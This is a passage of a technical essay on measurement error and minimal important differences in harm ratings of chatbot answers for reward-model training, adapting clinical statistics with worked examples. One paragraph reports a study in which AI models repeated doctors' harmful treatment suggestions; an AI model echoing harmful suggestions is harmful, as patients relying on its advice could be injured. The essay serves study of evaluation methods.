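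Using a single SEM also assumes that every response is rated with the same accuracy. In *The Single, Conditional and Person-Specific SEM*, Lek and Van De Schoot list the equivalent assumption in testing, that everyone is measured with the same accuracy, among the strict assumptions behind a single SEM. Harm ratings are unlikely to meet it. Raters nearly always agree about a flat refusal, while a half-helpful answer about medication may get anything from 0 to 3. If half the responses were refusals with an SEM of 0.3, the other half would need an SEM of 1.1 to produce the same overall figure.

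People often misread the SEM as well. It describes how ratings scatter around a known true score, so it does not give a likely range for the true score when only the rating is known. For example, if the average grade in the dataset is 1.5 and a rater gives one response a 3, an SEM of 0.80 does not mean that the response's true score probably lies between 2.2 and 3.8. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors*, an article on psychological testing, reports that this kind of confusion is widespread even in authoritative sources.

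Responses near the average are more common than extreme ones, so a grade of 3 is more likely to be too high than too low. The best estimate of the true score is 1.5 + 0.55 × (3 − 1.5), or 2.3. The standard error of estimation is SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or 0.60. The true score therefore has a two-thirds chance of being between 1.7 and 2.9, a range that does not include the rater's grade of 3.

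### The smallest detectable difference

The difference between two ratings contains two errors. If they are independent, their variances add up, so the typical error in the difference is √2 × SEM, or 1.14 grades. When two responses are equally harmful, 95 percent of the gaps between their ratings should fall within 1.96 times this amount:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 2.23 grades.

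A single rater's grades are whole numbers, so only a gap of 3 or 4 exceeds the limit. The crash-diet answers, graded 2 and 3, differ by 1, which is well below the limit. Rating error alone would make two equally harmful responses differ by a grade or more about 38 percent of the time.

The formula comes from clinical work on change in individual patients, but some studies calculate a "detectable" change differently. In *Score interpretation thresholds*, a study of quality of life in thyroid cancer, Singer, Sykiotis and colleagues (2026) averaged the SEM and half an SD. Their method would give 0.70 grades for the harm ratings instead of 2.23. A developer who takes a detectable difference from a published study should check which formula the study used.

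Even with this lower limit, the important changes in their study were mostly smaller than the detectable ones. On a fatigue scale from 0 to 100, patients considered a worsening of 8 points important, but the detectable change was 12. For improvement, the important change was 2 points and the detectable change was 11.

### More raters

Averaging several ratings of each response reduces the error. When *k* raters have independent errors, the variance of the sum of their errors is *k* times that of one error. Dividing the sum by *k* to get the average divides the variance by *k*², which leaves 1/*k* of the original. The SEM is the square root of the error variance, so it shrinks by √*k*, and the smallest detectable difference shrinks with it:

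smallest detectable difference with *k* raters per response = 2.23 / √*k*.

| Raters per response | SEM of the average | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Five raters per response are enough to detect a difference of one grade. Detecting half a grade takes 20, because precision grows only with the square root of the number of raters. The number of raters needed per response for a given gap is (2.23 / gap)², so a gap of 0.6 grades, the half-SD threshold, would take 14.

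Averaging several raters' scores also allows smaller steps. One rater can produce only whole-grade gaps, so any gap exceeds a threshold of 0.6 or 0.80, and neither threshold can separate small gaps from large ones. Singer and colleagues had the same problem with a voice scale that combines three questions and moves in steps of 11 points. The important improvement was 7 points, which no single patient could record. They recommend treating such a threshold as a benchmark for groups. With five raters per harm response, the average moves in steps of 0.2 grades, so a threshold of 0.6 becomes usable.

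The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose all raters of a response share a fifth of the error variance, perhaps because they are copies of one language model that misreads the same sentence. The smallest detectable difference then cannot fall below 2.23 × √0.2, or 1.0 grade, however many copies rate the response. Agreement between the copies would not reveal the problem, because they also agree when they share a mistake.

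### The same raters for both responses

The figures so far assume that different people grade the two responses, so the error includes differences in the raters' strictness. These differences cancel if one person grades both. If strictness makes up a quarter of the error variance of 0.65, removing it lowers the SEM from 0.80 to 0.70 and the smallest detectable difference from 2.23 to 1.93. With five raters per response, the smallest detectable difference is 0.86 if the same five grade both responses, compared with 1.00 for two separate groups.

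Radiologists have a similar choice when they judge whether arthritis has further damaged a patient's joints. They usually look at the earlier and later X-rays together. *Deciding on progression of joint damage in paired films of individual patients* concludes that when X-rays are read this way, the traditional smallest detectable difference overestimates how much damage must occur before a reader can reliably detect it. It recommends a separate calculation for paired readings, called the smallest detectable change.

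The reliability figure has to match how raters graded the responses. A common measure is the intraclass correlation. Its "absolute agreement" form counts differences in raters' strictness as error, so it suits responses that different people graded. In the example, it is 0.79 / 1.44, or 0.55. The "consistency" form leaves strictness out, so it suits pairs that the same person graded. In the example, it is 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.49), or 0.62. With this form, the SD in the SEM formula must also leave strictness out, which lowers it from 1.2 to 1.13. Using 0.62 with the original SD would make the SEM slightly too large.

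Published studies differ in what they count as error. *Cross-cultural adaptation and measurement properties of the French version of the Trinity Amputation and Prosthesis Experience Scales*, for example, included systematic differences between two rounds of a questionnaire. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines, identifies ten forms of the intraclass correlation and warns researchers not to calculate them all and report the largest. Doing so with harm ratings would make the error look smaller than it is.

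### What a gap below the limit is worth

The smallest detectable difference is the smallest gap in grades that would rarely occur between two equally harmful responses. A developer training a reward model instead needs to know how likely it is, for a given gap, that the response with the higher grade is more harmful.

If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of the true difference is the observed gap multiplied by the reliability. For a one-grade gap, this is 0.55 grades. The uncertainty around the estimate has an SD of √2 × SEM × √reliability, or 0.84. The probability that a gap of *d* grades has the right direction is therefore

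P = Φ(*d* × √reliability / (√2 × SEM)) = Φ(0.65 × *d*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Observed gap between single ratings | Responses picked at random | Responses to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grade | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 2 grades | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 grades | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The middle column uses the formula directly. But two answers to the same prompt are usually more alike than two answers from anywhere in the dataset, so more of the gap between their ratings is likely to be error. The last column therefore assumes that the variance of the true differences is half as large for such pairs. The figure of one half is also invented, and a developer would have to estimate it from real ratings.

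A gap of one grade is far below the limit of 2.23, but the response rated more harmful is actually more harmful about three times in four. With five raters per response instead of one, a one-grade gap between randomly picked responses would correctly identify the more harmful one 97 percent of the time. A developer could give the reward model these probabilities as soft labels instead of treating the order of every pair as certain.

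A difference too small to detect in one pair can be detected in the average of many. Suppose that a warning to see a doctor lowers the true harm of an answer by 0.3 grades, and that a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ in this way. In a single pair, this effect is hard to distinguish from the typical error of 1.14 grades. For the average gap, the smallest detectable difference is 2.23 / √1,000, or 0.07 grades, so an effect of 0.3 is easy to detect. Clinical researchers also divide the limit for one person by the square root of the number of patients to get the limit for a group. Singer and colleagues warn that applying the individual limit to a trial can mislead, because small but consistent changes in many patients can shift the average even if few patients exceed the limit.

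In the example, discarding every pair with a gap below 2.23 would remove more than four fifths of randomly picked pairs, even though about 72 percent of the removed pairs are graded in the right order. About 97 percent of the remaining pairs would be in the right order, but they would mostly compare very harmful answers with nearly harmless ones. The reward model would have few examples of finer distinctions, such as whether a risky answer includes a warning. The limit is more suitable for decisions about one pair, such as when a reviewer wants to cite two grades as proof that one answer was worse.

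This argument depends on rating errors cancelling out. If raters give lower severity ratings to any answer with a warning, even a useless one, the reward model will learn this mistake more firmly from a thousand pairs than from ten.

### Means and standard deviations of ordinal grades

All these calculations treat the grades as equally spaced numbers. A harm scale only puts the grades in order, and the distances between them are often unequal. Unequal spacing affects averages first, and then any threshold.

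Suppose two raters both give answer A a 2, while answer B gets a 1 and a 3. Both averages are 2. Now suppose the grades 0 to 4 stand for 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of harm. A's average is still 2, but B's is 2.5, so B is worse. If the grades instead stand for 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 units, A's average is 3 and B's is 2.75, so A is worse. Both sets of values keep the grades in the same order, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which set is right. The SD, effect size, SEM and smallest detectable difference also change with the values.

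The ends of the scale cause another problem. Nobody can rate a harmless answer below 0, so its errors all go upwards and do not follow a normal distribution. Suppose refusals get a 0 nine times out of ten and a 1 otherwise. Two such ratings will differ by a grade 18 percent of the time, even when there is no difference in harm. But the SEM is 0.3, which gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.83, so a one-grade gap would count as real, with an expected error rate of only 5 percent.

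If every rater gives an answer a 0, the ratings have no spread and their error appears to be zero. *Standard Errors and Reliabilities*, a note on Rasch measurement, points out that the uncertainty on an interval scale is then infinite. The answer could lie anywhere below the boundary between 0 and 1, so the raw grades are least informative for such answers, even though their error appears smallest.

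Developers can also avoid some of these assumptions by grading a sample twice and counting how often a response's two grades differ by one, two or more steps. If gaps of two or more steps occur in only 4 percent of repeats, a two-step gap exceeds ordinary error at about the 95 percent level, even if the grades are unevenly spaced. Developers should count mild and severe responses separately, since their errors may differ. To cover differences between raters as well, a different person should give the second grade.

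### Error and importance

These thresholds depend on the SD and reliability of the ratings, not on what is being rated or which differences anyone thinks matter. Ratings of how salty a soup is would produce the same thresholds as the harm ratings if they had the same SD and reliability.

The half-SD rule is the clearest example of a threshold that depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds a batch of prompts about weapons, and the variance of the true scores doubles from 0.79 to 1.58. The SD rises from 1.2 to 1.49, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.75. A difference of 0.7 grades between two diet answers was above the threshold and is now below it, although neither answer has changed. The SEM would stay at 0.80 if the new responses were as easy to grade as the old ones. De Vet and colleagues note that the SEM tends to be fairly stable across populations.

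But the SEM depends on the raters. If the developer hired careless raters and the error variance doubled, the SEM would rise from 0.80 to 1.14 and the smallest detectable difference from 2.23 to 3.16. Worse raters can detect less, but their carelessness doesn't reduce the importance of a given difference in harm.

Reviews of the clinical literature make the same objection. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) found that 29 of 47 studies used distribution-based methods, although these do not address clinical importance. *Minimal important difference to infer changes in health-related quality of life* (Jayadevappa, Cook and Chhatre, 2017) adds that the methods leave out the patient's perspective. One article that Flood and colleagues reviewed describes it as an abuse of terminology to call a distribution-based result a minimal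 clinically important difference.

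## What makes a difference in harm important

In medicine, the anchor that shows whether a difference was important usually comes from the patient. Devji, Carrasco-Labra and Guyatt (2021), in *Mind the methods of determining minimal important differences*, collected 3,389 anchor-based estimates, and about two thirds of them used a question asking patients how much better or worse they had become. Harm ratings have no equivalent, because the person who rates a chatbot's advice, such as a crash diet, will not follow it and does not know who will.

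### Who could take the patient's place

A patient who reports feeling "a little better" knows how she felt before and after, and judges by her own values whether the change was worthwhile. A harm rater has only the text of two answers. The harm has not happened and may never happen, so the rater must guess who will read each answer, what they will do, and how much they would mind the result. The rater seldom finds out whether the guess was right.

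A rater has one advantage over a patient, which is being able to read both answers side by side. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its draft guidance that patients may misremember how they felt before treatment, or judge the change mainly by how they feel now.

Medical evidence on using other people's reports in place of the patient's is limited. The FDA allows caregivers and clinicians to report changes they have observed, but none of the 50 studies that Terwee and colleagues reviewed used proxy reports.

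Affected people, domain experts, the developer's policy staff and the public could all judge harm. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may see a danger in a calorie target that other readers miss, but may not know how often such diets lead to a relapse. A doctor knows more about how often complications occur, but has no special authority over how much risk other adults should accept. Policy staff know which responses the rules forbid, though the rules may reflect legal risk and the company's reputation as well as harm. The public has a good claim to decide what a widely used system should treat as serious, but most people know little about rare complications.

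Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that risk assessments mostly take the viewpoint of the companies that provide or adopt AI systems. They want judgements from affected users, community representatives and domain experts. One of their examples is a Dutch system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The families lost money and were also treated unequally, and checking only the payments would miss the unequal treatment.

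Experts could estimate what is likely to happen if people follow each answer, and affected people and the public could judge whether one outcome is importantly worse than another. Policy staff are better placed to act on that judgement than to make it, because if they made it, any difference that the current rules ignore would count as unimportant.

### Four candidate anchors

| Anchor | What it measures | Where it fails |
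|---|---|---|
| A direct question: "Is A importantly more harmful than B?" | The judge's overall sense of importance | Judges differ over what "importantly" means, and one misreading can distort both the grades and the answer |
| A change in the action that a policy requires | Whether the developer's rules treat the responses differently | Rules have other purposes besides preventing harm, and they change |
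| A change in the class of real-world consequence | Whether a different kind of harm would follow | It misses large differences within a class, and most outcomes go unobserved |
| Expert judgement of written cases | Whether informed people see an important difference between two described outcomes | The answer depends on details that the case writer chose |

The direct question is the closest to clinical practice. It needs an answer option for a difference that is small but still matters, because a developer who counts only "much more harmful" will set the threshold too high. Medical researchers often make this mistake. Devji and colleagues judged that the anchor reflected a small but important difference in only 43 percent of the estimates they collected. It also helps if the people who answer the question did not grade the responses.

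The policy anchor resembles the part of the 1989 clinical definition that required a change in treatment. Suppose that, under a policy, staff approve diet answers that advise the user to see a doctor and send back the rest for a warning. The answers graded 2 and 3 then require different actions, so the difference between them is important. But if the policy is to send back everything graded 3 or above, the anchor only repeats the grades. The FDA excludes this by defining an anchor as a variable that does not come from the scores it helps to interpret.

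With written cases, judges read descriptions of two hypothetical people and decide whether moving from one person's state to the other's would be an important change. Terwee and colleagues point out that this method doesn't require following real patients. That is an even greater advantage for harm ratings, because developers can rarely follow users. They also warn that the average difference people call important will be larger than the smallest difference they call important.

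*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 published hospital cases to test whether AI models repeat a doctor's bad suggestions. Expert clinicians sorted the harmful suggestions into four tiers from the World Health Organization: mild, moderate, severe and death. Fourteen of the 21 model configurations repeated suggestions less often with each step up in tier. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 59 percent of the mild suggestions and 26 percent of those that could cause death. The models' behaviour therefore mostly followed the experts' tiers, although suggestions that could kill may also be more obviously wrong.

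These experts had an easier task than most harm raters because each case described a particular patient. Harm raters usually don't know who is asking, so they can't tell whether a request for a crash diet came from a healthy adult or a teenager with anorexia.

### Consequence levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

The severity levels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* show how a consequence anchor could work for a wider range of harms. They draw on film and video game ratings, emergency management and the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, among other sources. The same three levels apply to 19 categories of harm, from insults to national security threats. The examples in the last column are invented.

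| Level | Typical harm | Help needed to recover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, short-term effects on individuals | None from outside | A dieter feels weak for a few days and stops |
| Moderate | Severe harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, usually involving a breach of the law | Professional or government intervention | A dieter with diabetes collapses and needs hospital treatment |
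| Severe | Widespread, serious and lasting harm, often aimed at groups | National or international resources | A seller uses a chatbot's instructions to make a toxic slimming drug and poisons thousands |

A person can deal with a minor harm alone but needs other people's help with a moderate one. A dieter who feels weak can eat a meal, but one who collapses depends on someone noticing, an ambulance arriving and treatment working. If any of these fails, the harm may become permanent. Feeling weak for four days is worse than feeling weak for two, but the dieter can still fix it alone. The line between minor and moderate harm therefore gives a reason to call a difference important that does not depend on the numbers on a rating scale.

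A difference can be important even when both harms fall in the same severity level. A broken wrist and permanent paralysis could both be rated moderate because both need professional help. The definitions also combine features that do not always occur together, including legality, the number of victims and the help needed. The death of one dieter would most naturally count as moderate because it affects an individual, even though no intervention can reverse it. On the World Health Organization's scale, it would be in the highest tier. Choosing between these anchors partly means deciding how much weight to give to how badly each person is harmed and how much to give to the number of people harmed.

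Severity classes can also miss differences in likelihood, because the same response can lead to different outcomes for different people. Suppose 10,000 people follow each of the two diet answers, and 100 need hospital treatment without the warning, compared with 40 with it. A developer who classes each answer by its most common outcome will rate both as minor, and one who uses the worst outcome will rate both as moderate. The two answers get the same rating either way, although the warning prevents 60 hospital admissions.

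A better anchor for responses would be the probability of reaching each level of harm, here 1 percent versus 0.4 percent for moderate harm. Someone would then have to decide how large a change in that probability matters. The definitions don't specify this, and neither do the levels in OpenAI's scale, which combine severity and likelihood into one grade.

### What a usable anchor needs

An anchor can sound sensible and still fail. Devji and colleagues use "credibility" for the extent to which a study's design protects against a misleading estimate. Their advice, together with that of FDA and of Terwee and colleagues, gives five requirements:

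- The judges understand the anchor. FDA recommends testing it in cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they interpret a question. A developer could ask raters whether "professional intervention" includes a call to a pharmacist.
- The anchor is relevant, which means that it concerns the same thing as the score. A judgement of legal liability would be a poor anchor for ratings of harm to users.
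- The step that counts as important on the anchor is small but does matter to the people affected.
- Differences on the anchor correlate with differences in score. Terwee and colleagues set a minimum of 0.30 and consider the data unsuitable below it.
- The estimate is precise. Terwee and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients, ideally half of them improved, and a 95 percent confidence interval.

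Published studies often omit the information needed to check these points. In the collection by Devji and colleagues, 71 percent of the estimates had no reported correlation, 56 percent had no reported measure of precision, and for 22 percent the number of patients was unclear.

A correlation of 0.30 is a modest requirement, since the anchor and the score differences then share only 9 percent of their variance. But error in the harm ratings could make even a reasonable anchor fail to meet it. Suppose an anchor correlates at 0.45 with the true difference in harm, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. In the running example, with a reliability of 0.55 and pairs of responses to the same prompt, its correlation with the difference between single ratings would be only 0.28. Averaging the ratings of five raters per response would raise it to 0.39. A developer should therefore test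 an anchor on averaged ratings before rejecting it.

A very high correlation between an anchor and a score can also be a problem, because the comparison may be circular. In Critical Path Institute's *Expanding the toolbox to interpret meaningfulness of treatment effects* (2026), speakers compared three anchors from one clinical trial. The first correlated with the score at 0.12, and the severity groups overlapped too much for any boundaries to separate them. The second correlated at 0.54, enough to separate "none or mild" from "moderate or severe" but probably not all four groups. The third correlated at 0.82, but it was part of the same instrument as the score, so the speakers asked whether the comparison was circular. The same concern would apply if one rater graded a response from 0 to 4 and assigned its consequence level at the same sitting.

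*Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* (Igusa, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) shows the damage a weak anchor can do. The study followed 290 older people in a Japanese hospital who were recovering from spinal fractures. Therapists scored how much help each patient needed with physical tasks, on a scale from 13 to 91. To work out how large an improvement was important, the researchers used as their anchor whether the patient went home or to another facility, such as a nursing home. This seemed a good choice because older patients often strongly want to live at home.

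The correlation between going home and the improvement in score was only 0.09, so the two shared less than 1 percent of their variance. Igusa and colleagues suggest that one reason was Japan's public care insurance, which pays for help that lets even quite dependent people live at home. Whether patients went home therefore reflected the support available as well as their recovery.

With this anchor, a common method for finding the best dividing line gave a threshold of 31.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −12 to 42.5. At the lower end of that interval, a patient who had lost 12 points of independence would count as having made an important improvement. The interval was wide partly because 88 percent of the patients went home, which left few others to compare them with.

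Another method used the same anchor and gave 26.4 points, with a much narrower interval of 22.3 to 30.4. When an anchor contains almost no information, this method gives roughly the average change in the sample, which here was 28.6 points. The interval is narrow because 290 patients are enough to estimate an average, but it is little help in judging which changes matter. A developer with thousands of harm ratings could get an even narrower interval from an equally poor anchor.

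A policy anchor for harm could fail the same way going home did. If a company blocks some diet answers because of a lawsuit, the difference between blocked and permitted answers will partly reflect the company's legal position.

### One threshold or several

The FDA advises researchers to check that the same threshold applies at every starting score, and to both improvement and deterioration, before they use it for a whole scale. On a 0 to 20 scale, for example, patients would have to regard changes from 1 to 5 and from 11 to 15 as equally meaningful.

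Harm ratings may well fail the check on starting severity. A step from 0 to 1 might separate a refusal from a slightly careless answer with minor consequences at most, while a step from 2 to 3 might often cross into moderate harm. However, FDA warns that testing this by simply splitting the data by starting score can create a false pattern. Suppose a developer selects pairs in which the milder answer got a 0. Some of those answers are really more harmful and got a 0 by mistake, so the true gaps in these pairs are on average smaller than the observed ones. The threshold in observed grades would then seem higher at this end of the scale, even if the true threshold were the same everywhere.

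Another reason to expect several thresholds is that the effect of one extra grade depends on the type of harm. An extra grade may mean that a bomb works if the response gives advice about explosives, whereas for an insult it may mean only a few more hours of distress.

The direction of a difference matters when a developer compares a new model with the old one. The developer might reasonably treat a small rise in harm as more important than an equal fall, although clinical thresholds are often larger for deterioration than for improvement. Direction does not matter within a single pair, because "A is more harmful than B" and "B is less harmful than A" describe the same difference.

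Judges also differ in how large a difference they consider important. Terwee and colleagues assume that every patient has a personal threshold, and define the minimal important change as the average of these thresholds. Whatever value researchers choose, some people will find a smaller difference important and others a larger one trivial. The FDA therefore recommends a range that reflects most patients' views, and a wider one if results differ across anchors, studies or groups of patients. If thresholds for different types of harm ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 grades, a gap of 2 grades would be important for every type, but a gap of 1 would be important for only some.

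### A common scale or order alone

Separate thresholds are awkward for a reward model because it scores every response on one scale. A developer could divide each gap in grades by the threshold for its type of harm, but equal results would not mean equal amounts of harm. If the threshold were 1 grade for diets and 0.5 for weapons, a one-grade gap would count as 1 for diets and 2 for weapons. Yet the smallest important difference might be a hospital visit for diets and several deaths for weapons. Consequence levels such as those in *PKU-SafeRLHF* are more comparable because they use the same definitions for every category.

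Vei and colleagues doubt that numbers can meaningfully express the distance between harms. They argue that agreement on numbers is nearly impossible when harms range from mental distress to damaged reputations. They cite evidence that curators of a public database of AI incidents often gave the same incident different severity ratings. Their method therefore uses only the order of severity levels and measures how the incidents in each category are concentrated across those levels. They report that the ranking of categories stayed stable when they changed the severity order or added noise to the labels.

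Their method still relies partly on distances between severity levels. They explain that, when the data are purely ordinal, their measure is a linear transformation of an existing index that averages severity ranks. Averaging ranks treats every step between neighbouring levels as equal.

Ranking harms by severity may be enough to decide which to tackle first, and the plain loss of a reward model also uses only the order of two responses. But setting a reward margin that grows with the importance of the difference takes more than a ranking. As a compromise, judges can use consequence levels, which are only ordered but have boundaries with stated meanings. Judges can then say that two responses fall on opposite sides of an important boundary without putting a number on the distance between them.

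### From one threshold to score regions

FDA's draft guidance similarly keeps the idea of a smallest meaningful difference, which it now calls a meaningful score difference and usually gives as a range. It adds the regions mentioned earlier, such as "mild" and "moderate", and calls them meaningful score regions. In one example, patients complete a questionnaire scored from 0 to 20 and also describe their impairment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Researchers use the scores that go with each description to divide the scale into four regions of about 5 points. They must decide in advance, with support from patients or caregivers, whether a treatment has to move people by one region or more than one.

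Speakers at the Critical Path Institute meeting said that researchers interpreted scores in several ways in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that the field later narrowed to one main method, which uses patients' overall impressions as anchors for changes in score. That method did not always suit other kinds of measurement. But FDA has not replaced differences with regions. Its workshop slides, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), describe neither approach as "necessarily better" and advise researchers to choose the one that suits the measure and its use.

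The slides use invented trial data to show two ways of interpreting a result using regions of a scale. On a symptom scale from 0 to 24, the drug lowers the average score by 5.6 points compared with placebo, which takes the average patient from "moderate" to "mild". The probability of having no symptoms or only mild ones is 0.73 with the drug and 0.15 without it. A developer comparing two AI models could likewise report the share of responses at each consequence level next to the average grade, because the share of severe responses might differ greatly even when the averages differ little.

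The guidance, FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), is not final. FDA issued it in April 2023 as a draft labeled "Not for implementation". In April 2026, FDA (2026) listed the first three guidances in the series as final but gave only the draft date for this one, the fourth. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the drug company AstraZeneca has asked FDA to avoid the new terms and to use wording that makes clear whether a threshold applies to change within one person, change within a group or a difference between groups.

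FDA also says that a simple scale may need no separate threshold if interviews confirm that patients experience each category as meaningfully different. A harm scale could meet that condition if every grade described a different outcome and affected people confirmed in interviews that the differences mattered to them. A one-grade difference would then be important by design, although a single pair of ratings could still be wrong about whether that difference existed. A scale that labels only its ends, from "not harmful" to "completely harmful", doesn't define the steps in between, so it would still need an anchor.

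## Calculating the important difference from an anchor

Analysts calculate a minimal important difference (MID) from an anchor by comparing the anchor's results for pairs of responses with the gaps between their harm grades. Clinical researchers have several methods for doing this, and different methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of two or more for the same data.

In the running example, each response has one rater, and the gap for a pair is A's grade minus B's, so it can be negative. The gaps have an SD of 1.70, which is the SD of single grades (1.2) times √2. A judge reads the pairs, with A and B in random order, and answers "Is A importantly more harmful than B?" The judge says yes for 30 percent of the pairs. Because the order is random, the judge would presumably find B importantly more harmful in about another 30 percent, which leaves about 40 percent with no important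 difference.

### The average gap in the "slightly more harmful" group

The oldest method needs an anchor with several levels, such as "about the same", "slightly more harmful" and "much more harmful". The MID is the average difference in ratings across the pairs that the judge called "slightly more harmful". Terwee and colleagues reviewed 28 anchor-based studies, 24 of which used a version of this method.

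The result is a typical difference for the group, but the MID should be the smallest one. Suppose judges call a response "slightly more harmful" when the gap is 1 to 2 grades, and the gaps are spread evenly over that range. The smallest important difference is 1, but the average is 1.5. If the judges kept "much more harmful" for gaps above 3, "slightly more harmful" would cover gaps from 1 to 3. The average would then rise to 2, but the smallest important difference would still be 1.

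Mistakes in the anchor instead lower the estimate, because they add pairs with no important difference to the group and so reduce its average. In *Effect of present state bias on minimal important change estimates*, Terluin, Fromy and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on 3,240 simulated samples of patients with a known true threshold, which averaged 3.0 points on a 30-point questionnaire. When the simulated patients remembered their earlier state correctly, the group average was too high by a mean of 0.9 points, with an SD of 2.5 across estimates.

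Some researchers subtract the average change in the "about the same" group. This would make little difference for harm ratings, because the average gap in that group should be close to zero when the order of the responses is random.

### The ROC cut-off

Another method treats the gap as a diagnostic test for the judge's verdict. For each possible cut-off, the analyst calculates the share of "yes" pairs at or above it (the sensitivity) and the share of "no" pairs below it (the specificity). Plotting these results gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The analyst usually chooses as the MID the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

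The table applies this to the running example. It assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, rounded to whole grades.

| Pair counts as importantly different if the gap is | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 1 or more | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| 2 or more | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 3 or more | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.21 |

Unlike the group average, the ROC method uses all the pairs and looks for the gap in ratings that best separates "yes" verdicts from "no" verdicts. The best rule here is to count every gap of one grade or more as important. This places the minimal important difference (MID) somewhere between 0 and 1 grade, and ratings in whole grades cannot narrow it further. But Terwee and colleagues warn that the ROC method is biased unless half of the verdicts are "yes".

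### Predictive modelling and its correction

Predictive modelling estimates almost the same boundary, but it fits a smooth curve to all the data. The curve is a logistic regression, in which the log odds of a "yes" equal C + B × gap. The intercept C is the log odds when both responses have the same grade, and the slope B is the amount each extra grade of gap adds. In the example, C is −1.37 and B is 1.2, so the probability of a "yes" is 0.20 for equal grades, 0.46 for a gap of one grade and 0.74 for a gap of two.

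The MID is the gap at which this probability equals the overall share of "yes" verdicts. Uchida, Shirakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke*, write the formula as

MID = (log odds of a "yes" − C) / B.

The overall share is 30 percent, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 and their natural logarithm is −0.847. The MID is therefore (−0.847 + 1.37) / 1.2, or 0.44 grades.

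At a gap of 0.44, the judge says "no" 70 percent of the time, the same rate as for a pair picked at random. Lundquist, Øiestad and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal important change of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score*, treat a value found this way as a lower bound because any larger change makes an important improvement more likely than it is for a patient picked at random. The estimate is too low when fewer than half the verdicts are "yes", as here, and too high when more than half are.

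The adjusted form corrects for this:

adjusted MID = MID − (0.8 / anchor reliability − 0.5) × SD of gaps × correlation × log odds.

The correlation, here 0.57, is between the gaps and the yes-or-no verdicts, whose reliability is 0.6. The constants 0.8 and 0.5 come from simulations. For the example,

adjusted MID = 0.44 − (0.8 / 0.6 − 0.5) × 1.70 × 0.57 × (−0.847) = 0.44 + 0.68 = 1.12,

or about 1.1 grades. The correction more than doubles the estimate.

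The adjusted MID depends heavily on the anchor's reliability. It would be 0.85 with a reliability of 0.8 and 1.67 with a reliability of 0.4. An older version of the correction, which Uchida et al. and Lundquist et al. still use, leaves out the anchor's reliability and would give 0.65 for the same data.

The correction was developed for change within patients, and nobody appears to have tested it on pairs of responses, which differ in ways that could matter. When the responses in each pair are randomly ordered, the share of "yes" verdicts can hardly exceed 50 percent, so the correction nearly always raises the MID. One response may also appear in several pairs, so the errors in those pairs are related.

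The correlation of 0.57 is also suspiciously high. If the judge's errors were independent of the raters' errors, and the reliabilities were 0.6 for the anchor and 0.55 for the grades, the correlation could be at most about 0.44. A higher figure suggests that the same people graded the responses and answered the anchor question. With separate judges, the adjusted MID would be about 0.8. The example still uses 1.1, but a developer who found such a correlation in real data should suspect that the MID was too high.

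### The chance that a gap is important

A gap of two grades is larger than 1.1, but this does not prove that the true difference is. As before, the best estimate of the true difference is 0.55 times the observed gap, with a standard error of about 0.85. The chance that the true difference exceeds the MID is therefore

P = Φ((0.55 × gap − 1.1) / 0.85).

The table compares this chance with the probability of a "yes" from the logistic regression.

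| Observed gap | Judge says "importantly more harmful" | True difference exceeds 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grade | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 2 grades | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 3 grades | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 4 grades | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The judge's verdicts also contain errors, and in this example some coincide with the errors in the grades. This makes the middle column look more certain than it should.

When a randomly chosen pair of answers differs by one grade, as the crash-diet answers do, the direction of the gap is usually right, but the chance that it reflects an important difference is only 0.26. That chance would be 0.19 without any grades, so the observed gap adds little information. For a two-grade gap, the chance is no better than even.

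More raters help mainly with larger gaps. With five raters per response, an average gap of two grades has about a 0.9 chance of reflecting an important difference. The chance for an average gap of one grade rises only to about 0.3, because the true difference is then probably close to one grade, which is below the threshold of 1.1.

Psychologists call this use of the reliability Kelley's method. It is the most accurate linear method on average, but *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be substantially biased for extreme true scores. For harm ratings, it would tend to underestimate the largest true differences, such as the one between a refusal and working instructions for a weapon. The estimate also depends on the dataset, because the same gap in ratings gives a smaller estimate in a batch with lower reliability.

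Fischer, Verkuilen and Ho, in *PROMIS® Health Organization (PHO) 2021 Conference Abstracts*, used questionnaire scores from 185 people with chronic lung disease to calculate the probability that a patient had really changed. They did this by drawing 1,000 plausible true scores for each measurement. A developer could do the same for harm ratings and count how often the difference between two plausible scores exceeds the MID.

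### How far the estimators diverge

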